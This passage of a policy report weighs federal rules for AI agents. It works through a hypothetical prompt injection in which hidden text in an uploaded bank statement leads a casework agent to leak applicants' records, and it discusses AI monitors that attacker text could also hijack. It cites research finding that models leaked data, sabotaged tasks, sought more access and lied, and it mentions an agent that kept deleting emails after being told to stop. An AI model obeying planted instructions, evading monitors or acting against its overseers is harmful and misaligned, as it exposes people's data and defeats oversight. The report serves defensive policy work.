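| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Count queries about other cases |
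| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Plant harmless test attacks |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyze evidence | Save the traces before restarting |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Block the agent's credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Repeat the attack after the fix |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Warn applicants and their banks |
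| Report | 9. Notify government | Notify CISA |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish a summary that wouldn't help attackers |

Under the first practice, an organization should decide in advance how it will respond to particular scenarios and automate those responses. It should also be able to block or end an agent's activity quickly, and should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. The second practice includes drills, criteria for rating an incident's severity, and a channel for outsiders to report problems, which would have helped the bank that noticed thieves using the benefits agency's files.

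NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. The agent that used the payroll password would have caused a control incident.

The hidden-instruction leak would not count as one, because under the guidance an agent that follows a prompt injection is acting on instructions, even though they came from an attacker. This distinction makes sense for developers who want to know whether a model misbehaves by itself, but it is less useful to an agency in the first minutes of an incident, when nobody knows why the agent is opening strangers' files. The agency should have one procedure for both kinds of incident and work out the cause later.

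### Attacks by other people's agents

CISA has also advised organizations on the separate problem of attackers who use agents to break into their systems. On December 3, Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA had found such intrusions across government and critical infrastructure. CISA urged tighter access controls and advance authorization, which presumably means letting responders act without first asking for approval. The article appears to describe CISA's voluntary November 30 alert.

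GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) describes an emerging trend of attacks in which agents carry out several stages with minimal human input. In one case from June, attackers had agents look for new techniques in security research, test malicious code against security products and report the results.

An agency can switch off its own agent if it misbehaves, but someone then has to do the agent's work by hand. It can't switch off an attacker's agent, so it has to block the accounts and isolate the machines that the attacker is using. Incident statistics should count incidents involving the two kinds of agent separately, because a rise in attacks by outside agents wouldn't show that the government's own agents were unsafe.

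CISA's point about speed applies to both. The casework agent made 30 forbidden queries and sent six emails in under three minutes, so an attack like this will be over before staff can meet to decide on a response.

### An escalation ladder

An agency can adapt its existing incident plan to cover agents. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), written under an executive order, give civilian agencies standard procedures. At the NIST workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that the usual stages of incident response still work for agents, but that each has a specific weakness. For example, responders usually contain an attack by cutting off part of a network, but with an agent they have to revoke its permissions.

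The ladder below is a new proposal that the benefits agency could add to its existing plan. Only the deadlines marked "binding" come from federal rules.

| Level | Trigger | Who acts | Time limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold | A run makes a second query outside the open case, emails an unknown address or tries an unassigned credential | The program that runs the agent | Immediately | Pauses the run and alerts the duty analyst |
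| 2. Review | A hold, a caseworker's concern or an outside warning | Duty security analyst | 10 minutes | Reads the trace, then releases the run or moves to level 3 |
| 3. Stop | The agent obeyed a document or exceeded its access, or the analyst can't tell what happened | Duty analyst, case-system manager or head of casework | 5 minutes | Stops the whole deployment and tells the top-level security team |
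| 4. Incident | The security team finds that data or a system may be compromised | Head of security operations | 1 hour (binding) | Notifies CISA, and tells the privacy official and authorizing official |
| 5. Major incident | The event might meet OMB's definition | Chief information officer, with the security, privacy and system leads | 24 hours to decide | If major, notifies CISA and OMB within 1 hour, and Congress and the inspector general within 7 days (binding) |

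The agency should record a name, a phone number and a deputy for each role on every shift. The program should stop the deployment automatically if the duty analyst doesn't respond within ten minutes. The agent shouldn't run when nobody is on duty.

A hold on the first outside query would cause about 50 false alarms a day, because the agent legitimately needs to look up a related case in about 50 of its 1,000 daily cases. Waiting for a second query would avoid most of them. But an attacker who guessed the rule could make each file trigger only one outside query, and 40 such files could expose 2,000 people. The monitoring program should also count outside queries across all runs and raise an alert if the daily total rises well above 50.

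### Who can stop the agent

In a crisis, people may hesitate to shut down a system if they think they will be blamed for the disruption. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, argued in Security Magazine that response plans should specify who can order a network shutdown and how the organization will protect that person politically. Plans for stopping an agent should do the same. The benefits agency could promise in writing not to punish anyone on the list for stopping the agent in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

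A false alarm does fairly little harm. The casework agent handles 125 cases an hour and saves ten minutes on each, so an unnecessary one-hour stop would add about 21 hours of staff work. By contrast, a single hijacked run could expose 2,000 people's data in three minutes.

Stopping the agent should therefore be easy and restarting it harder. Any one of the three people at level 3 could order a stop, and nobody could overrule it until the review was complete. The head of casework, who has a backlog to clear, could order a stop but not prevent one. Only the authorizing official could approve a restart, after seeing what went wrong and the results of a new test. According to Johnson, the October guidance is meant to involve executives more in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. That suits a restart, but getting an executive's approval for an emergency stop would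 take too long.

#### What a stop involves

Closing the program that runs the agent may not be enough. Its emails could still be waiting in a queue, and someone who had stolen its password could keep using it. At the benefits agency, a stop would have five steps:

1. Block the agent's account at the database and its access to email.
2. Hold any messages that it has not yet sent.
3. End all current runs and refuse new ones.
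4. Save the traces, the uploaded files and the exact configuration.
5. Tell caseworkers to process cases by hand.

The order matters because blocking the account limits the damage even if a later step fails. The agency also needs to know how quickly the block works. If the agent's credentials last 15 minutes and the block only prevents it from getting new ones, a hijacked run could continue for up to 15 minutes.

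Other systems may depend on the agent. Saul (2026), in slides for the NIST workshop, advises organizations to build a decision tree in advance that covers what they can isolate without breaking essential services and the consequences of doing nothing. Saul heads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to security incidents. If the agent edits records, the agency would also have to decide what to do with half-finished changes.

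Staff should test the procedure before launch and perhaps every three months afterwards. They could replace the model with a script that keeps making queries and sending emails to a test address. They could then order a stop without warning the duty analyst in advance, and measure how long queries or emails continue to succeed after the order. At least one test should take place outside office hours. If a contractor runs the agent, the contract should let the agency order a stop directly and require the contractor to take part in the tests.

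### The leak, minute by minute

Suppose the benefits agency had this ladder when the applicant uploaded the bank statement with hidden instructions, and the agent still had its original access and email tool.

- **10:14:09.** As before, the model receives the hidden order.
- **10:14:20.** The agent makes its first query for other applicants and gets 50 people's records. The program allows this, since some cases need an outside lookup.
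- **10:14:24.** A second outside query returns another 50 records. The program pauses the run before the agent can do anything else and alerts the duty analyst.
- **10:16.** The analyst opens the trace and finds the hidden order.
- **10:19.** The analyst orders a stop. About six other runs are in progress, and all of them end.
- **10:20.** A test query confirms that the agent's account no longer works. The analyst calls the top-level security team.
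- **10:30.** The team identifies the event as an incident, which makes notice to CISA due by 11:30.
- **10:50.** A search of older traces finds the same paragraph in nine earlier files, which the agent had ignored.
- **11:10.** The head of security operations notifies CISA, choosing "other" as the attack type and explaining it in the notes.
- **15:00.** The chief information officer and colleagues decide that the incident is not major, because the agent read 100 people's records and sent none of them out.

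The privacy official then assesses the breach. The risk to the 100 people is probably low, since the attacker never received their records. The authorizing official keeps the agent switched off until staff have limited its access to the open case and repeated the attack.

In the original version, the attacker received 1,500 people's details. The automatic hold accounts for most of the difference. If the program had only sent an alert, the analyst would have opened the trace at 10:16 and ordered the stop at 10:19, but the agent would have finished sending the emails before 10:17. A quick human response would have shortened the investigation and prevented further leaks, but it would not have kept those 1,500 people's details from the attacker.

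### Human reviewers and AI monitors

The triggers at level 1 are simple rules in ordinary code. They are fast, and an attacker can't suppress their alerts with persuasive text, but they catch only what somebody thought to specify. If a hidden instruction made the agent leave a damaging fact out of a summary, none of these rules would detect the omission; a person or another system would have to read and understand the trace.

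People could review every trace in a small deployment. But at five minutes per trace, reviewing all 1,000 of the casework agent's daily runs would take 83 hours, about half the time the agent saves. Reviewers would also get tired, and most would finish reading long after any harm was done. Reading 20 random traces a day would give them a 2 percent chance of seeing any particular attack, so random checks are better for finding common mistakes than rare attacks.

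AI monitors can read everything, and leading developers already depend on them. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the testing organization METR, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in test environments. Painter attributed this to the volume of data. An agency with dozens of busy agents would have the same problem.

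A monitor can fail for the same reasons as the agent it watches. If both use the same model, they may share the same blind spots. An attacker's text could also hijack the monitor as well as the agent. Johnson reports that the October guidance cautions against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain agents, but the sentence quoted in support concerns only testing controls with both people and AI before using them. The advice is still sound, and security experts have told CyberScoop that combining human oversight, technical controls and AI works best.

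False alarms limit how well a combination can work. Suppose an AI monitor catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless runs, and that one run in 10,000 is an attack. Over ten working days, the monitor would raise about 100 false alarms about the casework agent and, on average, 0.9 real ones. Analysts who see about 110 false alarms for every real one will probably start dismissing alarms quickly. The agency could reduce the number of immediate alarms by having the monitor pause a run only when the agent is about to do something consequential, such as sending an email, and save other flags for a daily review.

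The agency can test its monitoring, escalation and stop procedures by planting harmless attacks. Each week, someone outside the security team could upload a few test files with hidden instructions, including some written to persuade the monitor that nothing is wrong. The agency would record how many files the monitor caught, how many of those the analysts wrongly dismissed, and how long it took to stop the agent each time. The tests should use invented applicants so that a failure doesn't expose anyone's records.

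## How such duties compare with existing federal rules

The benefits agency now has an exposure record for each attack category, a record of its compensating controls, a trace of every run and an escalation ladder. If a federal rule imposed these four duties, some of the work would be new and some would repeat what agencies already do. The table compares each duty with seven existing rules or groups of rules. A cell marked "partly" cites the closest clause, and "absent" means no clause is close enough to cite.

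| Duty | FISMA and SP 800-53 | M-26-14 (logging) | M-25-21 (using AI) | M-25-22 (buying AI) | BOD 26-04 (patching) | FedRAMP (cloud services) | Privacy impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure record | Partly: RA-3, PL-2 | Absent | Partly: impact assessment | Partly: 4(a), list of risks | Absent | Partly: certification package | Partly: section 208(b) |
| Compensating controls | Covered: SP 800-53B, tailoring | Absent | Partly: fail-safe practice | Partly: 4(d), access for testing | Partly: deadline factors | Partly: AGU-USE-RSG, secure settings | Partly: section 208(b), security |
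| Agent trace | Partly: AU-2, AU-3 | Partly: Appendix B | Absent | Partly: 4(d), monitoring | Absent | Partly: KSI-MLA-LET, event types | Absent |
| Escalation | Partly: IR-6 | Partly: Appendix B, item k | Partly: oversight practice | Absent | Partly: forensic triage | Partly: incident notices | Absent |

Existing federal rules fully cover only one of the 28 cells, and that rating is borderline. SP 800-53B's conditions for using a compensating control include nearly everything the duty requires, but they don't apply to safeguards added to the baseline, which include most defenses against prompt injection. A strict assessor would therefore mark the cell "partly".

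The rules marked "partly" in the table do not together create a complete duty, because they apply to different deployments. M-25-21's risk practices cover only high-impact AI, M-25-22 covers only AI that an agency acquires, and FedRAMP covers only cloud services. If an agency ran a free model on its own servers for work that wasn't high-impact, only the general controls, the logging memo, the patching directive and the privacy impact assessment would apply.

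Three other recent instruments, Executive Order 14409 and OMB memoranda M-26-05 and M-26-04, would be marked "absent" in every row, but they still affect what CISA may order and what agencies can find out from vendors.

### Patching and the June executive order

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline for fixing a software flaw on four questions:

- Can the public reach the vulnerable machine or program?
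- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of those that attackers have already exploited?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three of the four questions for every flaw with a CVE number, the standard public identifier, and the agency must answer the first itself. If all four answers are the worst possible, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also do "forensic triage", a check for signs that someone has already broken in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives a range of 3 to 60 days for other cases, and some low-risk flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. Agencies must meet these deadlines from December 7, 2026.

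The directive covers the ordinary software around the casework agent, such as the program that extracts text from uploads. It doesn't help with the hidden-instruction attack, because there is no faulty program to patch. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch. Some agent flaws do get CVE numbers, including EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, but Microsoft fixed that one on its own servers and customers had nothing to install.

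The question about public exposure is also a poor fit for agents. Agencies must identify and tag the assets that someone outside their network can reach at an internet address. The casework agent's host could be inside the network and count as unexposed, even though any applicant can get text to the model by uploading a file.

The compensating-controls cell is marked "partly" because an agency can change its deadline by reducing the danger, for example by taking a system off the internet. The escalation cell is more doubtful because triage is compulsory in certain cases, but its timetable is only recommended. CISA's guidance suggests defining the scope of the problem within 2 hours, collecting evidence within 24, and deciding whether to escalate between 48 and 72. The timetable starts when CISA adds a flaw to its catalog, so it would be no use against an agent that leaks 1,500 people's details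 in three minutes.

Eight days before CISA issued the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order gave CISA 30 days to release directives and guidance that would speed up the defense of civilian systems, expand AI-enabled defensive tools and widen access to security tools. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Under the order, the section on this early access cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

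According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector. But the order mentions AI agents only in a passage on prosecuting people who use them to access data unlawfully, and it sets no duty for the agents that agencies run themselves. Its instruction to defend civilian systems is broad enough for CISA to cite in a directive on agents, though the instruction's 30-day period ended in early July.

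### Buying AI

In 2022, OMB began requiring agencies to collect signed statements from software producers confirming that the producers had followed secure development practices. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), or M-26-05, ended that requirement in January and called the process "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and have assurance policies that match their risks. They may ask producers for the signed statement or for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components.

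For the benefits agency, such a list would be useful evidence in the exposure record on compromised suppliers. It would show which text-extraction library the product used, though probably not how the vendor had trained the model or when it last changed a filter. Since M-26-05, the agency has had to negotiate for the list. In that memo, OMB complained that the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", and critics could say the same of a new duty that required seven exposure records per agent.

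The main rules on buying AI are in OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22. They apply to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews them. They exclude intelligence agencies, AI bought for national security systems and common commercial products with AI embedded in them. Where the memo applies, a contract must:

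- let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the system's performance, risks and effectiveness
- give the agency the access and time to run independent tests, or let the vendor run them under close supervision
- describe the vendor's own testing procedures
- permanently ban the vendor from training public or commercial AI on the agency's non-public data without its explicit consent

The independent tests must use data that the agency has chosen and that the vendor should not be able to see. A vendor that knew the benefits agency's 600 malicious test files could tune its filter to block exactly those.

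M-25-22 never mentions logs, but its monitoring clause comes close to requiring an agent trace. A contracting officer could argue that the clause implies a right to records of an agent's tool calls, because an agency can't monitor the agent's risks properly without them. However, OMB gives quarterly or twice-yearly checks as examples of regular monitoring, which sounds more like a performance review than a log feed. The memo also leaves important terms to the agency's discretion. Agencies should "consider" requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features, and OMB only encourages them to require a rollback if a new version performs badly.

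It is unclear whether the memo covers a call-center contractor whose staff choose to use their own agent. Its scope excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally, but its privacy section calls for contract terms whenever a contractor uses AI to handle federal information that identifies people. A cautious agency would include those terms, since FISMA protects the information whether or not the memo applies.

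OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out an order against what the administration calls "woke AI" by requiring that the language models agencies buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. It is relevant here because agencies must also request the acceptable use policy, the model or system card, user guides and a way to send feedback. A system card often reports how well a model resists prompt injection. OMB allows agencies to use these documents more broadly when they compare bids, provided they state this in the solicitation.

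An agency can also ask for other information, such as system prompts and details of red teaming, but only if it bears on truthfulness or neutrality. The agency should, where practicable, avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it.

### FedRAMP and cloud services

FedRAMP lets many agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud vendor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the program now calls the result a "certification", to avoid confusion with an agency's ATO. Classes B, C and D correspond to the old low, moderate and high levels, and Class A is for newcomers who plan to move up. Certifications come in two types, the older Rev5 and its intended successor, 20x. The program is still in transition, and FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full 20x certification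 at Class C on November 2.

Vendors must now report every quarter on accepted vulnerabilities, major changes and incidents. They must also sort significant changes into three types, which matters to an agency that revisits its threat model whenever the AI model changes.

| Kind of change | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|
| Routine recurring | None |
| Adaptive: no substantive new risk that needs in-depth assessment | Within 10 business days after the change |
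| Transformative: likely to affect existing risk decisions | 30 business days before, then three further notices |

The vendor decides how to classify each change. If it classified a new model version as adaptive, the benefits agency could run the casework agent for two weeks on a model the agency had never tested. The vendor might classify a small adjustment to a safety filter as routine, in which case the agency would never hear of it. A contract could prevent this by requiring advance notice of any change to the model or its filters.

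Incident notice rules have a similar limit. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that a vendor's first notice is due between 15 minutes and one business day after an incident, depending on the incident's severity and the service's class. Notice is required only if the incident affects, or is likely to affect, federal customers' data. But in the hidden-instruction attack, the vendor's service would have worked as designed while the agency's own tools sent out the records, so the vendor might see nothing to report.

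FedRAMP's logging rules apply to the vendor's own operations. FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026) calls for a vendor to keep a list of the events it logs, store the logs in a central, tamper-resistant system and review them. None of its indicators calls for the vendor to give customers a copy of the logs.

The program does help somewhat with exposure records. Since November, its public marketplace has listed the outside services each product depends on and shown which of them lack certification. The benefits agency could use this list to check whether a certified assistant sends text to an uncertified company.

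### If a vendor refuses to share

Under the rules for agencies that FedRAMP (2026) published in June, an agency must not require a certified service to supply information or materials beyond what FedRAMP requires, unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP. Agencies may still ask for clarification. The restriction is meant to keep the process efficient, because a shared assessment loses its value if every agency adds its own questionnaire.

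It is unclear whether a request for agent traces would break this rule. A trace records the agency's own agent handling the agency's data, so it looks more like part of the service than extra security paperwork. Until FedRAMP decides, the safest course is for the delegate to sign a finding of need before the agency issues the solicitation.

A vendor's refusal to share its logs matters more if the vendor also runs the program around the model. If the benefits agency runs that program, it can record every request, document, tool call and email itself, and would lack only the records of what happened inside the vendor's model and filters. If the vendor hosts the whole agent, all of these records are on the vendor's servers. The agency would still be responsible for logging under M-26-14, but without the vendor's logs it would have nothing to search after a leak.

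A refusal to share test results does less damage than missing logs. The agency could run its own tests under M-25-22, which would be better evidence, but nobody can log a run after it has happened.

Agencies also often buy models through resellers rather than from the developer. OMB acknowledges that the information available then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate, and a reseller can't hand over logs it never receives. The agency therefore has the most leverage before it signs. It can make delivery of traces a condition of the contract, and the authorizing official can refuse an ATO without it. A threat to switch off the agent is much less credible once caseworkers depend on it.

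### Privacy impact assessments

Section 208 of the E-Government Act requires a privacy impact assessment that states what information the agency will collect and why, how it will use and secure that information, who it will share it with, and what choices people have. The chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews the assessment, and the agency publishes it where practicable. The section doesn't apply to national security systems.

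OMB's 2003 guidance on section 208, M-03-22, calls for a new or updated privacy impact assessment when a change to a system creates new privacy risks. One of its examples is new technology that opens several stores of data and creates new ways to expose them. OMB was thinking of databases and web pages, but the example describes the casework agent well. The guidance therefore counts against an agency that adds an agent to an existing system and argues that its old assessment still holds because the agent reads the same files for the same purpose.

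The assessment has to explain how the agency will secure the data, but not prove that the safeguards work. The official could write "role-based access controls protect the system" without mentioning the service account's access to two million records or the email tool. An exposure record would require the official to disclose both, at least inside the agency. The two documents could share a description of the data, with the attack routes left out of the public one, so that applicants would at least learn that an AI agent reads their bank statements.

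### Treating AI models as insiders

The federal government already has rules for people who could misuse legitimate access. It checks staff before granting them a security clearance, keeps vetting them afterwards and monitors what users do on classified networks. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) proposes extending this approach to AI models with comparable access. The paper comes from researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and the AI Policy Network.

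The official definition of an insider threat requires authorized access and the use of that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models now meet both parts. Models run on classified military networks, and agents that Defense staff build on the GenAI.mil platform can work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data. In experiments, models have leaked information, sabotaged tasks, tried to gain more access and lied about it. But most insider-risk rules apply only to "a person" or "personnel", so existing programs may not cover models.

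They recommend three measures for models in high-stakes government work:

- adversarial tests in the specific setting where the model will work, to see whether it would misuse its access
- continuous monitoring that reports and blocks misaligned actions
- controls that prevent harm even if the model gets past the tests and the monitoring

A full program would also define in advance what behavior disqualifies a model from access and how to contain the model, revoke its permissions and review the case. These measures would overlap heavily with the exposure record, the compensating controls and the escalation ladder. The proposal is less specific about records and sets no minimum for what to log.

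Pistillo and colleagues overstate the likeness when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. They accept that misbehavior in a contrived test doesn't mean a model will behave that way at work. An agency can run the same test on a model a thousand times, which it can't do with an employee, but it can't deter a model with the threat of prison. A flaw in a model is also present in every copy, while one employee's betrayal is little evidence that another employee will do the same.

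Still, the comparison is useful for prompt injection, which the proposal barely discusses. A hijacked agent is an unwitting insider, like a clerk whom a fraudster has tricked over the phone. Insider programs treat the clerk's mistake as a risk to manage. Defining "person" to include software would bring agents into programs that already have staff, budgets and senior officials in charge. But the change would mostly help agencies that handle classified information, because the monitoring rules were written for classified networks. The benefits agency might have no such program to extend.

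### Defense

Congress has gone further for the military than for civilian agencies. Section 1512 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to adopt a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems. The policy must address threats specific to AI, including prompt injection, model tampering, data leakage and supply chain attacks, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. It was due within 180 days, in mid-June 2026. Section 1513 requires the department to develop a security framework for AI contractors and write it into its procurement rules.

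An earlier act, for fiscal year 2024, required the department to develop a bug bounty program that rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws in the AI models the department uses.

Section 1512 comes closer than any other federal law to requiring a threat model for AI, because it names particular attacks and binds the department by statute. But it leaves the department to write the policy, and it doesn't require a separate record for each deployment, a minimum trace or a deadline for escalation. It also doesn't cover tax or benefits records at civilian agencies. A civilian version could copy its list of threats and add the four duties.

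M-26-04, OMB's memo on buying language models, exempts only national security systems, so it applies to the military departments' ordinary systems. CISA's directives also exempt certain other systems that the Defense Department operates. A personnel office on a military base might therefore have to follow OMB's rules when it buys a language model but not CISA's deadlines for patching the server the model runs on.

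### Which instrument could create the duty

Five kinds of instrument could make the four duties compulsory, or at least help to.

| Instrument | Reach | Speed | Permanence | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum | Executive agencies, usually without national security systems | Months to write, up to a year to take effect | Until OMB replaces it | OMB, inspectors general and GAO |
| Binding operational directive | Civilian executive agencies | Weeks or months | Until CISA or OMB changes it | Reports to CISA, often automated |
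| NIST overlay | Anyone who adopts it | 2027 or later for agents | Until NIST revises it | None by itself |
| Contract clause | One vendor | The next contract or renewal | Ends with the contract | Withheld payment or termination |
| Statute | Any agency that Congress names | Often years | Until Congress amends it | Auditors, hearings and budgets |

An OMB memorandum has the widest reach of any measure the executive branch can take alone, but it may not last. M-25-22 replaced an earlier memo on buying AI after about six months, and the software rules that M-26-05 rescinded had lasted just over three years. Agencies that have seen several policies replaced or rescinded may wait to see whether a new one lasts before spending money on it.

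A directive is faster and easier to check. Under BOD 26-04, agencies must automatically report which known flaws they have fixed to a dashboard that CISA can see, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). A directive can also affect vendors. In a June notice, FedRAMP (2026) brought forward its new vulnerability rules for cloud services by almost six months, to December 7, to match the directive. Vendors that still don't comply after March 7, 2027, will lose their certification. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives* asks agencies not to seek answers from each certified vendor, though they must collect answers from uncertified vendors themselves.

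This works for patches because a scanner can detect whether a machine has one, but a scanner can't judge the quality of an exposure record. A directive would suit the parts of the duty that produce numbers, such as the share of an agent's tool calls that appear in its trace, or how many minutes a drill took to stop it. Directives also have a legal limit because, as CISA explains, they exist to carry out policies, principles, standards and guidelines that OMB has issued. A directive on traces could rely on M-26-14, but one that required exposure records would have a stronger legal basis if OMB had asked for them first.

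Of the five instruments, only contract clauses directly bind a vendor to deliver its logs. But each agency has to negotiate them separately, and a small agency has little bargaining power. A standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's common purchasing rules, would solve that problem but would normally need a formal rulemaking.

A statute would last longest and could cover both Defense and civilian agencies. It would also be the hardest to correct, and a law that listed today's attack categories could soon look dated. Congress could avoid this by setting the four duties in law and leaving the details to OMB, as it did with FISMA. A similar bipartisan Senate bill from 2024, the PREPARED for AI Act, would have required agencies to assess the risks of AI before buying it and to put incident reporting into contracts, but it never became law. Any bill pending in December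 2026 must pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, or be reintroduced in the next. Instead of waiting for a separate vote, sponsors often add a bill to the annual defense act. Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act, the civilian law behind M-25-22, as part of the defense act for fiscal year 2023.

Inspectors general could put some pressure on agencies without any new duty. In recent years, they have used a shared set of questions in their annual FISMA evaluations to rate each agency's security program on a five-level scale, where level 4 counts as effective. If they added a question about whether the agency has a threat model for each agent with access to sensitive data, many agencies would write one, because a poor score is public and embarrassing. However, inspectors general can only recommend changes, and some of their offices would need training to tell a good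 exposure record from a bad one.

The most practical combination would probably be an OMB memorandum setting out the four duties, a CISA directive for the parts that agencies can count, and a standard contract clause requiring vendors to supply traces. OMB could start with the clause, because M-25-22 already requires contracts to let agencies monitor the AI they buy. Adding the words "including logs of prompts, retrieved content and tool calls" would resolve the largest uncertainty with little effort.

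## Whether a separate duty for agents is justified

OMB could impose the four duties by memorandum, but it would need a good reason to add to rules that agencies already struggle to follow. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Agents create risks that general security controls miss.
2. Agencies won't address those risks unprompted, because other people bear much of the harm.
3. Written duties change what agencies do.
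4. The gain is greater than the cost.

If any of these is false, the argument fails.

### Whether general controls miss the risk

An agency can follow the general rules without asking what a hostile document might make its agent do. Chu makes this point more formally with a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another layer. For example, a virus scanner on the upload page can't detect a false entry in the agent's memory. The theorem is a modest result, because it follows almost directly from treating the layers as separate, but it partly explains why adding more controls of the same kind may not help.

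Chu also sorted published research into 28 combinations of layer and timescale. Seven had no published defense, and three of those seven had documented attacks. A duty couldn't require a defense that doesn't exist, but it could require an official to sign for the remaining risk.

The main rival view is that general rules are enough if agencies apply them properly. If the benefits agency had strictly applied AC-6, the least privilege control, the casework agent could have read only the open case. On this view, new rules are unnecessary and could even make things worse. Experts whom GAO consulted about AI in cyber defense named fragmented regulation as a key challenge, and one of GAO's policy options is to harmonize cybersecurity requirements.

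However, an official who knew that caseworkers can open every case might give the agent the same access and believe this complied with AC-6. OMB could prevent this with a short instruction on applying AC-6 to agents, which would be much less than a full duty. But that instruction wouldn't require anyone to save the text an agent reads or to name a person who can stop the agent.

The rival view also assumes that agencies apply the general rules, but they often don't. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), from the inspector general of the Department of Agriculture (USDA), examined the department's 82 operational AI uses. A binding departmental regulation requires every system to have an authorization to operate (ATO) before it runs, but 73 of the 82 uses had started without one. The department had also missed M-25-21's deadlines for updating its policies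 and writing one on generative AI. The inspector general asked for the department's reviews of eight uses that looked high-impact, but officials had not done or documented the reviews as required. USDA OIG concluded that the department had prioritized adopting AI over securing it.

The list of uses came from the 2024 inventory, so probably few of them were agents, but the finding still supports arguments on both sides. General rules did not protect the department, because it had not applied them. But a department that skipped the ATO might skip an exposure record too, and none of USDA OIG's four recommendations was for a new federal rule. The department agreed to all four and plans to have a process by December 31, 2026, for reviewing already authorized systems when someone adds AI to them.

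### Whether agencies would act unprompted

Economists call harm to people who had no part in a decision an externality. A leak from the benefits agency would mostly hurt applicants, while the agency would benefit from the time the agent saves.

Some invented figures show how this could affect the agency's choice. Suppose one attacker a year uploads 200 malicious files, which would expose an expected 2,000 people's records under the agent's original access. If each exposure costs the applicant $200 in stolen money and lost time, and costs the agency $10 for letters and phone calls, the totals are:

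applicants: 2,000 × $200 = $400,000

agency: 2,000 × $10 = $20,000

Limiting the agent to the open case would take 2.5 staff hours a day. Over 250 working days at $60 an hour, that is $37,500 a year. The agency would lose money by doing this, even though it would prevent harm worth more than ten times the cost.

Applicants can't put much pressure on the agency either. They can't apply to a different agency, and few of them would know that an AI agent reads their files. The Privacy Act lets people sue for damages, but they must show that the agency acted intentionally or willfully and that they lost money as a result.

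One objection is that officials do suffer when data leaks. The director of OPM resigned in 2015 after intruders stole the records of more than 20 million people. But most leaks are far smaller, and the official who approved an agent may have changed jobs before anyone discovers the damage. Without traces of what the agent did, nobody may ever connect the leak to it.

A stronger objection is that many agencies are already too cautious. Mahmood (2026) makes this argument in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration. Mahmood cites NIST's AI center, CAISI, as saying that worries about agent security "hinder adoption today" in federal agencies. On this view, good security standards would speed up adoption by giving officials the confidence to approve agents.

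Mahmood wants CAISI to publish voluntary guidance that each organization can tailor to its own work, along with free monitoring tools for those that can't build their own. The guidance would cover limited data access, isolated environments for running code, tamper-resistant logs, and monitoring by both people and AI. Mahmood is skeptical of relying on human approval alone.

The paper relies on officials' statements and examples of agents going wrong, such as one that kept deleting a Meta employee's emails after being told to stop. It doesn't show that any agency adopted agents faster after getting a standard. The reasoning is plausible, but a binding standard could give officials as much confidence or more, because those who met it could cite it if something went wrong. Mahmood does not oppose binding rules in general, and suggests that Congress impose minimum security standards on all large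 AI developers.

Agencies also differ in how cautious they are. Some hold back, but the Department of Agriculture ran 73 AI uses without an authorization to operate (ATO). FedScoop reports that, according to the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, the department gave clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight, which limited its ability to monitor errors. Guidance would help cautious agencies, but agencies in a hurry can ignore it.

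### Whether written duties change behavior

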